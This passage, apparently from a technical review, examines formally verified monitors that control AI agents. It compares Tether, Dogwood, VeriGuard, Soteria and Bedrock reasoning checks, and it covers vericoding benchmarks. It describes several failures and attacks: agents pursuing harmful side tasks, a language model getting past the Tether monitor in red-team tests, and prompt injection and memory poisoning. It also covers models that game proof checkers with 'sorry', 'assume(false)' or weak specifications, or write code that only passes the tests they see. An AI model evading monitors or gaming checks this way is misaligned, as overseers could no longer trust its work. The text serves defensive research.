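\text{write } r:\quad & \sigma'(r) = \sigma(r) \sqcup T \\
\text{copy } r \text{ to } d:\quad & \sigma'(d) = \sigma(r) \sqcup \mathit{loc}(d)
\end{aligned}$$

where $\mathit{loc}(d)$ is a label for the folder that contains $d$. If the agent reads a Sensitive file and then writes a note, the note becomes Sensitive, since the agent may have used what it read. Copying a file doesn't change $T$, because the agent can copy a file without seeing its contents. Otherwise, one harmless backup of a Sensitive file would restrict everything the agent did afterwards.

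A second scale, from Trusted to Untrusted, works the same way for data from outside. Tether's definitions and proofs apply to any system of labels in which every pair of labels has a least label at least as strict as both.

Dogwood could express this rule for a single copy by checking whether the agent had earlier copied a sensitive file into the one it is trying to upload. Each additional copy in the chain would require a longer condition. Labels cover chains of any length because each copy passes on the result of the previous ones. VeriMon's recursive rules likewise cover any number of a process's ancestors. However, Tether does not yet count actions or add up amounts, so it could not enforce the spending limit.

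### What Lean proves about the policies

The updates and the policy language are defined in Lean, the proof assistant that Cedar's team uses. Lean runs these definitions as the monitor, and the theorems are about the same definitions. Unlike Cedar, the monitor has no separate production program, although Sistla and colleagues suggest Cedar's method for anyone who needs a faster version.

Four theorems hold for every policy in the language:

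- If a rule refuses an action, adding more rules to the same policy cannot allow it.
- If a policy requires a second policy, it cannot allow anything that the second one refuses.
- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- A refused action leaves the labels and the agent's privileges unchanged.

The first and third resemble the theorems about Cedar's authorizer. They show that the language behaves predictably, but a user can still write a bad policy in it.

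The team therefore also proved seven properties of the particular policy that they used in their experiments, which has 24 rules. These properties hold for sequences of actions of any length. One is that an agent that starts without Secret data never receives any. The first part of the proof is an induction like the one for the spending limit. The invariant is $T \sqsubseteq \mathit{Sensitive}$, which means that $T$ is at most Sensitive. Only reading a resource or receiving data from the network can change $T$, and the policy refuses both if the data's label is above Sensitive. So whenever the policy allows a read,

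$$T \sqsubseteq \mathit{Sensitive} \;\wedge\; \sigma(r) \sqsubseteq \mathit{Sensitive} \;\Rightarrow\; T \sqcup \sigma(r) \sqsubseteq \mathit{Sensitive}.$$

By itself, this invariant shows only that the label stays low. A faulty update rule could drop the Secret label when the agent copies a file, and the invariant would still hold when the agent read the copy. The theorem therefore has a second part, which tracks the data independently of the labels and states that no data that began as Secret reaches the agent.

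Other properties are that Secret data stays on the local network, that the agent cannot change protected system files, and that it cannot gain higher privileges after it has seen Sensitive or Untrusted data. All seven properties are prohibitions, so a policy that refused every action would also satisfy them. Experiments are needed to measure how much useful work the actual policy permits.

### From system calls to abstract actions

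The Lean theorems are about abstract actions such as "copy $r$ to $d$", whereas a running program makes system calls, which are requests to the operating system. A component called Isolate connects the two. It runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system, so that changes do not reach the real files, and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy. It records the system calls, translates them into abstract actions and sends these to the Lean monitor. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes and releases the requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

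The translation follows simple rules. If a program has read one file and then writes to another, Isolate reports a copy. If it has read several, Isolate reports that the program combined them. If it prints to the screen, Isolate reports that the agent has read every file that the program read. Some of these reports will be wrong. A script may read `a.txt` for its settings and write unrelated results to `b.txt`, but Isolate will treat `b.txt` as a copy of `a.txt`. Sistla and colleagues chose these rules because system calls do not generally reveal which input bytes influenced which output. They accepted false alarms from overly strict labels because overly lenient ones could let sensitive data out.

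No proof connects the system calls to the abstract actions. If Isolate failed to report a copy, the label on the new file would be too low. The Lean theorems would still hold, but the monitor could allow an upload that the policy was meant to stop. The team tested the translation from system calls to actions by fuzzing, which uses random inputs. A generator produces a plan, such as "copy file 1 to file 2, combine files 2 and 3, upload the result". The test tool translates the plan directly into the correct abstract actions. It also turns the plan into a shell script, choosing at random among ways to carry out each step, and runs the script under Isolate. The Lean monitor then checks both the correct actions and those reported by Isolate, and the tool compares the resulting decisions and final labels.

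This is differential testing, with the plan as the specification. As with Cedar's policy generators, it can find only the faults that the generated inputs expose. To look for other gaps, the team asked a language model to get past the monitor in ten small tasks. The model succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version. After the team fixed the faults that these attempts and the fuzzing revealed, the rate fell to zero in the third version, though ten tasks are too few to show that no faults remain. Isolate's failures have specific causes that a programmer can find and correct, unlike a language model's misjudgment of a command.

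Besides Isolate, the trusted base includes the operating system kernel, the system-call tracer, the temporary file system, the network proxy, and Lean's compiler and runtime. Most of this software is unverified, and it is far larger than the policy language the team proved theorems about.

### Results on two coding benchmarks

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from MonitoringBenchHonest, which contains system administration tasks, and LinuxArena, which contains software engineering tasks in simulated production systems. The agent did only its assigned task in the harmless runs and also pursued a harmful side task in the others. The team used the same 24 rules for every task, but set the labels and the lists of permitted files and hosts for each task based on its description.

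For comparison, they ran the same tests with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews proposed actions. The version they tested used Claude Sonnet 5, once with its default instructions and once with the text of Tether's policy:

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default | 315 of 344 | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
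| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

With the policy in its instructions, the language model blocked fewer harmless runs than Tether did, but it missed 37 harmful ones. Its verdict on the same run could also change when the team repeated the test, whereas Tether's Lean monitor always gives the same verdict if it receives the same actions.

Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 were for unrequested changes to protected files, and 7 were for contact with hosts not mentioned in the task. Sistla and colleagues think Tether was right to flag these, and suggest that it could prompt the user instead of refusing. The remaining 17 came from commands that opened Secret or Sensitive files unnecessarily, such as a search through the whole file system. A monitor that observes only system calls cannot distinguish such a search from a deliberate attempt to read the files.

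There are three reasons not to expect the same figures in practice. First, the tests include only runs in which Isolate could observe every action and Tether had a model of it, so the "344 of 344" result applies only to cases that suit the method. Second, the team refined its policy by trying successive versions on benchmark runs, so it used knowledge of the tasks that an administrator would not have about future ones. It also had no separate set of tasks for testing the final version. Third, attacks are much rarer in ordinary use. If one run in a thousand were harmful, a monitor with these rates would raise about 46 false alarms for every real one.

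Tether cannot catch many harmful runs because the harm lies in the content. For example, an agent with permission to edit a program's source code may add a fault. The abstract action is the same as for a useful edit, so no rule about files and labels can tell the two apart. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena require a judgement of content, although they do not state clearly which runs they counted in the total. They suggest pairing Tether with a language model that makes this judgement and outputs it as another abstract action. The proofs would then depend on the language model being right, just as the robot's proof depended on its distance reading being right.

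Other runs used databases or background processes. Tether cannot follow data through these in detail, but it can detect and block them. According to the team, blocking them would cover another 36.3% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% on LinuxArena. A complete ban would heavily restrict software engineers, whose programs often need both.

Nobody has compared Tether with Dogwood on these tasks. AWS has since released Strands Box, which uses Dogwood rules to control agents that run shell commands and code, but Sistla and colleagues could not use it for their tests because its built-in shell does not run arbitrary Linux programs. This restriction makes it easier to translate an agent's actions into formal events, since AWS decides in advance which operations exist. Tether accepts any program, so it has to infer what the program did from system calls, and Tether's developers could only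 test that inference.

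## Language models that write the rules, the code and the proofs

Specialists wrote the rules, the code and the proofs for nearly all the systems described so far. Language models can now attempt all three tasks, which could reduce the work either route requires. How much work they save depends on how much of the result people still have to check. Software can check a proof, but someone has to read a rule to find out whether it expresses what people intended.

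### From a policy document to logical rules

Automated Reasoning checks are part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's service for screening language model output. Unlike Dogwood, they apply to the text of an answer. A company uploads a document, such as an airline's refund policy, and a language model translates it into variables and logical rules. Whenever a chatbot answers a customer, language models translate the question and answer into the same variables, and an SMT solver checks the result against the rules.

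An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, illustrate this with admission to a park. A ticket costs 50 dollars, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a 10-dollar processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the price in credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value, but the discount then falls to 25%. Tax adds 10%. A senior asks whether 35.40 dollars is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The cost without credits, and with 15 dollars' worth of them, is

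$$\begin{aligned}
\text{without:}\quad & (37.50 \times 0.60 + 10) \times 1.1 = 35.75 \\
\text{with:}\quad & (37.50 \times 0.75 + 10 - 15 + 9) \times 1.1 \approx 35.34 .
\end{aligned}$$

The money is enough if the visitor buys credits first. Two older Claude models accepted the chatbot's answer, but the solver found the exception.

Let $M$ be the rules, $P$ the facts in the conversation and $C$ the chatbot's conclusion. The solver first checks whether $P$ contradicts $M$, because a contradiction implies every conclusion. Otherwise, the answer is valid if $M \wedge P$ implies $C$, and invalid if it implies $\neg C$. If $M \wedge P$ implies neither, as in the park example, the solver returns one case where the answer is right and one where it is wrong.

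The solver's verdict can be wrong if the translation is wrong. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months of service can take parental leave. If a full-time employee mentions 18 weeks of service and the translator records 18 months, the solver will prove that this person can take leave. To reduce such errors, three language models translate each answer separately, and by default the checks accept a translation only if all three agree. This doesn't help if all three make the same mistake.

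A translation can also leave something out. In an example from AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a student claims to be allowed to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the checks may find the claim valid. They should list the untranslated words as a warning, but they never block an answer themselves, so the application has to act on the warning.

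### What "99% accuracy" measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced the service, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) still claimed "up to 99% accuracy". The 2025 announcement doesn't describe a test that produced the number, but An and colleagues report a result above 99% for a measure they call soundness.

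They used 563 questions with answers about policy documents. In 377 cases the answer was correct. The team made most of the others wrong deliberately, for example by removing a necessary condition. They ran each case three times, which gave 1,689 decisions, and calculated

$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong answers approved}}{\text{all decisions}} = 1 - \frac{10}{1689} \approx 99.4\% .$$

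In earlier sections, a single missed violation would make a monitor unsound. Here, a system that approved every answer would still score 67%, and one that approved none would score 100%. The checks were closer to approving none, as they approved only 14.9% of the correct answers. Their accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

| Method | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved |
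|---|---|---|
| Checks, three translators must agree | 10 of 558 | 169 of 1,131 |
| Checks, one translator | 27 of 558 | 317 of 1,131 |
| Three language models as judges, all must agree | 30 of 558 | 366 of 1,131 |
| One language model as judge | 35 of 558 | 400 of 1,131 |

With one translator, the proportion of approved answers that were wrong was about the same for the checks as for a language model that simply judged the answer. Requiring agreement helped the checks much more than it helped the judges. Part of this difference comes from the solver, which can recognise that two differently written formulas mean the same thing.

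An and colleagues defend the low approval rate by arguing that approving a wrong answer does more harm than sending a correct one to a person for review. The chatbot can also use the solver's feedback to revise its answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that passed the checks from 9% to 46%. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

The main test used the generated rules without human correction. In a smaller study of an airline's refund policy, several hours of human revision raised approvals of correct answers from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced approvals of incorrect answers from two to none out of 18. Part of the improvement may come from fitting the rules to the tests, since the team held back only about a third of the tests during the revision.

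The solver helped with this revision. The policy first states that passengers who did not travel get no refund if the flight operated, and later makes an exception for people denied boarding. The language model had translated both passages as rules without exceptions, so when a test included a passenger denied boarding, the solver found that the rules contradicted each other.

Reviewing every rule is harder for long documents. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a tool that revises a policy until it passes the customer's tests. This saves work, but a missing exception will remain if no test covers it.

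### Well-formed rules with the wrong meaning

A language model's mistakes in meaning are more dangerous than its mistakes in syntax, because a verification tool rejects a malformed formula but accepts a well-formed one that expresses the wrong rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for agents, reports that models' translations of rules into formal languages are usually well formed but often wrong in meaning. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the right meaning.

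This range may not hold for current models or other formal languages. The survey covers work since 2022. Dantas and colleagues give seven of its nine main claims their lowest certainty rating because each of those seven rests on only one or two studies.

*NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports much better results for temporal logic. It has several language models write a formula for the same sentence, compares the formulas' meanings, and uses the differences to guide the models towards a common answer. It reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strict datasets, but the team had first removed 48.43% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. The results suggest that models can translate clear sentences well, but a company's policy documents may contain many unclear ones.

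On legal texts, the main obstacle was a gap in the vocabulary of basic statements used to build the formulas. Kekatos and colleagues had a similar problem with agents' tool calls, where changing how tool names were mapped to events affected the results far more than changing the monitor did.

### VeriGuard: generated code and generated conditions

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write the monitor's code as well as its specification. The user describes a rule in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending e-mail outside the company. The model writes a Python function that allows or denies an action, and a second prompt produces conditions for the function to meet. VeriGuard then improves both in three stages:

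1. A model looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible interpretation.
2. A model writes tests and corrects the function until it passes them.
3. Nagini, a Python verifier built on Viper, tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the error message goes back to the model for another attempt, up to a fixed limit.

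The finished function runs as a monitor and checks each of the agent's actions before it takes effect.

Suppose a user who wants to limit total spending asks for "a spending limit of 5,000 dollars". The model might read this as a limit on each payment, write the test `amount <= 5000`, and generate the condition that the function must allow exactly the payments of 5,000 dollars or less. The proof would succeed because the specification contains the same mistake as the code. Each route in the spending-limit example had a correct specification, so it detected a test that ignored the total. The user might notice the mistake in the first stage, and Miculicich and colleagues say that the user must check the generated conditions.

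The proof also doesn't cover the function's inputs. While the agent runs, another language model reads the agent's instructions and output and fills in the function's arguments, such as the list of recipients. If that model misses an outside address, the function will correctly allow the incomplete list, and the e-mail will break the rule. Dogwood avoids this by taking the arguments directly from the tool call.

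Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, whose attacks include planted instructions and false entries in an agent's memory. Without a defence, about half the attacks succeeded for three of the four underlying models, and 64% succeeded for the fourth. VeriGuard reduced the success rate to zero for all four. A language model that judged directly whether each action followed the rules did the same, but agents completed 12 to 23 percentage points more of their tasks with VeriGuard.

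Much of this advantage may come from how VeriGuard responds to a violation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 44.6% of tasks when VeriGuard only stopped the forbidden tool call, and 63.3% when it also told the agent which rule the call would break and asked for a new plan. The benchmark can't show whether the proof made the agents safer, because the attack success rate had already reached zero before the verification stage. The proof may still matter for inputs outside the benchmark.

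VeriGuard was tested on two access-control benchmarks. It made every decision correctly on questions about hospital databases, and 95.1% to 97.2% of decisions correctly on web tasks. AGrail, a guardrail that relies on a language model for its checks, did slightly better on the web tasks, at 98.4%.

### Soteria: verifying the plan before it runs

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies the agent's plan instead of the monitor's code. Before calling any tools, the agent writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan specifies the calls, their order, and the conditions for each branch. Dafny then tries to prove that every path through the plan follows the rules, meets each tool's preconditions, and cannot get stuck.

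For example, an airline requires its agent to check that no flight on a reservation has already been flown before cancelling it. In slightly simplified form, the rule is

$$\forall c \in \mathit{Cancel}\;\; \exists c' \in \mathit{NoFlown}:\;\; c' \prec c \,\wedge\, \mathit{id}(c') = \mathit{id}(c) \,\wedge\, \mathit{result}(c') = \text{true},$$

where $\prec$ means "comes before". Suppose the agent's plan looks up the reservation, checks that the customer booked within the past 24 hours, and cancels. Dafny rejects this plan because it never checks whether a flight has been flown. The agent can then repair the plan before it has changed anything.

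Verifying a plan can also help with rules that require a later action, which a monitor of Schneider's kind cannot enforce because it cannot make the agent act. One rule requires an agent that has written a file to read it back afterwards. Soteria can reject a plan if any successful path omits the read.

The agent may still depart from its plan, and Dafny may fail to prove some of the rules. Soteria therefore also checks every call with a runtime monitor. He and colleagues measured the effect of each part on 50 airline tasks, adding one at a time:

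| Parts in use | Violations, GPT-5.4 mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 27 | 44% and 32% |
| Plan verification added | 10 | 24 | 46% and 32% |
| Reusable parts of plans added | 12 | 22 | 50% and 38% |
| Runtime monitor added | 0 | 0 | 60% and 62% |

The monitor prevented most of the violations. Zero violations is the expected result because the monitor enforces the same rules that the experiment uses to count them, so the result doesn't show that the rules capture the airline's policy. He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added missing ones while checking the results.

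The success rates are better evidence that plans are useful. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative. Its plan gives a blocked agent a permitted way to continue. By contrast, Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to continue.

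Language models drafted Soteria's rules, and people then compared the drafts with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24 to 41 formulas. Planning and verification raised the average cost of an airline task with Opus from 32 to 80 cents, but on long file-management tasks the average cost fell from 97 to 43 cents because the agents wasted fewer steps.

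### How often models can write code with a proof

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models, given a formal specification, can write both a program and a machine-checked proof that it meets the specification. One task is to add two binary numbers, represented as lists of zeros and ones. The specification requires the result to be a list of zeros and ones that represents the sum, but it gives no method for adding. The model usually gets five attempts and receives the checker's error messages after each failure.

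The models succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, which Amazon already uses in production. Dafny and Verus leave many proof steps to an SMT solver, whereas in Lean the model has to write more of the proof. The three sets of tasks also differ. About 63% of the usable Lean tasks came from a collection with no Dafny or Verus versions, so the gap in success rates cannot be attributed to the languages alone.

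The success rate for proving existing Dafny programs correct rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Language models have improved considerably since these tests, so the 2025 results probably underestimate current performance. But most of the tasks involve only a single function. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a more realistic test, Dalek Bench, in which a model must repair incomplete proofs in an existing Lean project. The model must work with the project's own definitions and lemmas and may not change the specification.

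Larger projects provide some evidence from outside such benchmarks. Language models wrote most of the SymCrypt proofs, and also proofs for Tether. In *Toward Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues used coding agents to get from written requirements to verified code for an infant incubator, a common example in safety engineering. This took 25 minutes and about 4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Their comparison runs had not succeeded after 33 minutes and nearly 19 million tokens. The faster runs used guidance prepared by experts, and the 25 minutes exclude the time spent preparing it.

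### Why the author of a proof need not be trusted

A proof assistant checks every step the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it. If the model invents a lemma or skips a case, the checker rejects the proof. The failed attempt wastes time and computing power, but it does not get a false theorem accepted. Similarly, a verified checker lets people accept WhyMon's verdicts without a proof that the monitor itself is correct.

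This works only if the model has submitted a complete proof of the right statement. Lean lets a user write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Verus lets a programmer write `assume(false)`. Everything follows from a false assumption, so any program that starts with this line passes. Bursuc and colleagues search the model's output for such shortcuts, including some they discovered during their experiments. They also insert the output into a fixed file that contains the original specification, so the model can't replace it with an easier one.

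Bugs in the checker remain a risk, as they were for IronFleet. A person would probably notice if the checker accepted an obviously false claim they had written, but an automatic system that makes thousands of attempts and stops at the first success might not.

### Proofs of weak specifications

A reliable checker can still accept a useless program if the specification is too weak. Bursuc and colleagues examined a sample of translated specifications and found a handful that allowed trivial solutions. Some had lost requirements in translation, and in others the human authors had left something out. In the extreme case, the postcondition is just `true`, which every program satisfies. Contradictory preconditions have the same effect. If a payment function has to work only for amounts that are both above and below zero, any code will pass.

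A spending limit that blocks every payment still meets a weak specification. A programmer would probably notice the problem, but it would go undetected in a system that accepts the first verified program.

Ordinary tests can expose some of these programs. With a cap of 5,000 and a total of zero, the monitor should approve a request for 1,000, so a test of this case would reject the function that refuses everything. Bursuc and colleagues withhold the available tests until the model has finished, because a model that sees the tests can write a program just to pass them. Fonseca and colleagues' method of switching off parts of a verified program is also more useful when a model has written the specification.

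### Which route gains more from cheap proofs

If proofs took less work, existing code would probably benefit most. Proofs took most of the work on seL4, and Cedar's engineers tested their Rust code instead of proving it correct, partly because they expected to have to rework code for the proofs at each release. If a language model could update the proofs overnight, this would be a much weaker reason to rely on testing. The production code could stay in Rust or C, which engineers already know how to debug.

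*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) extends this approach to languages that lack a good verifier. Language-model agents translate the program into a language designed for verification. They also translate the property to be proved and a description of the libraries the program uses. The proof is then about the translated program. The paper warns that this is not end-to-end verification, because formal evidence does not cover all the translations or the description of the environment. Proofs about the original Rust or C code do not need this particular translation.

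There is also a case for deriving a new monitor instead of verifying an existing one. Few programmers can write Lean or Isabelle, so a model that can removes one of the main obstacles to writing a monitor in a proof assistant. It could also write much of the extra proof needed to optimize a monitor such as VeriMon. A model writing a new program can choose code that is easy to prove correct, as Bursuc and colleagues allow in their benchmark, whereas someone verifying an existing program may have to deal with code written only for speed.

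Language models seem to help more with verifying code after it is written than with derivation, because proofs were the largest part of the work in verification. Even when proofs are easy to produce, code extracted by derivation still needs a suitable compiler and runtime, and engineers still have to understand it when something goes wrong. The evidence is indirect, since none of these studies had the same model build one monitor by both routes.

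The difference is probably small for a new monitor with simple rules. A person could write the spending limit's proof in minutes with either method. Eliminating that work would save little time compared with the time needed to decide whether refunds count towards the limit.
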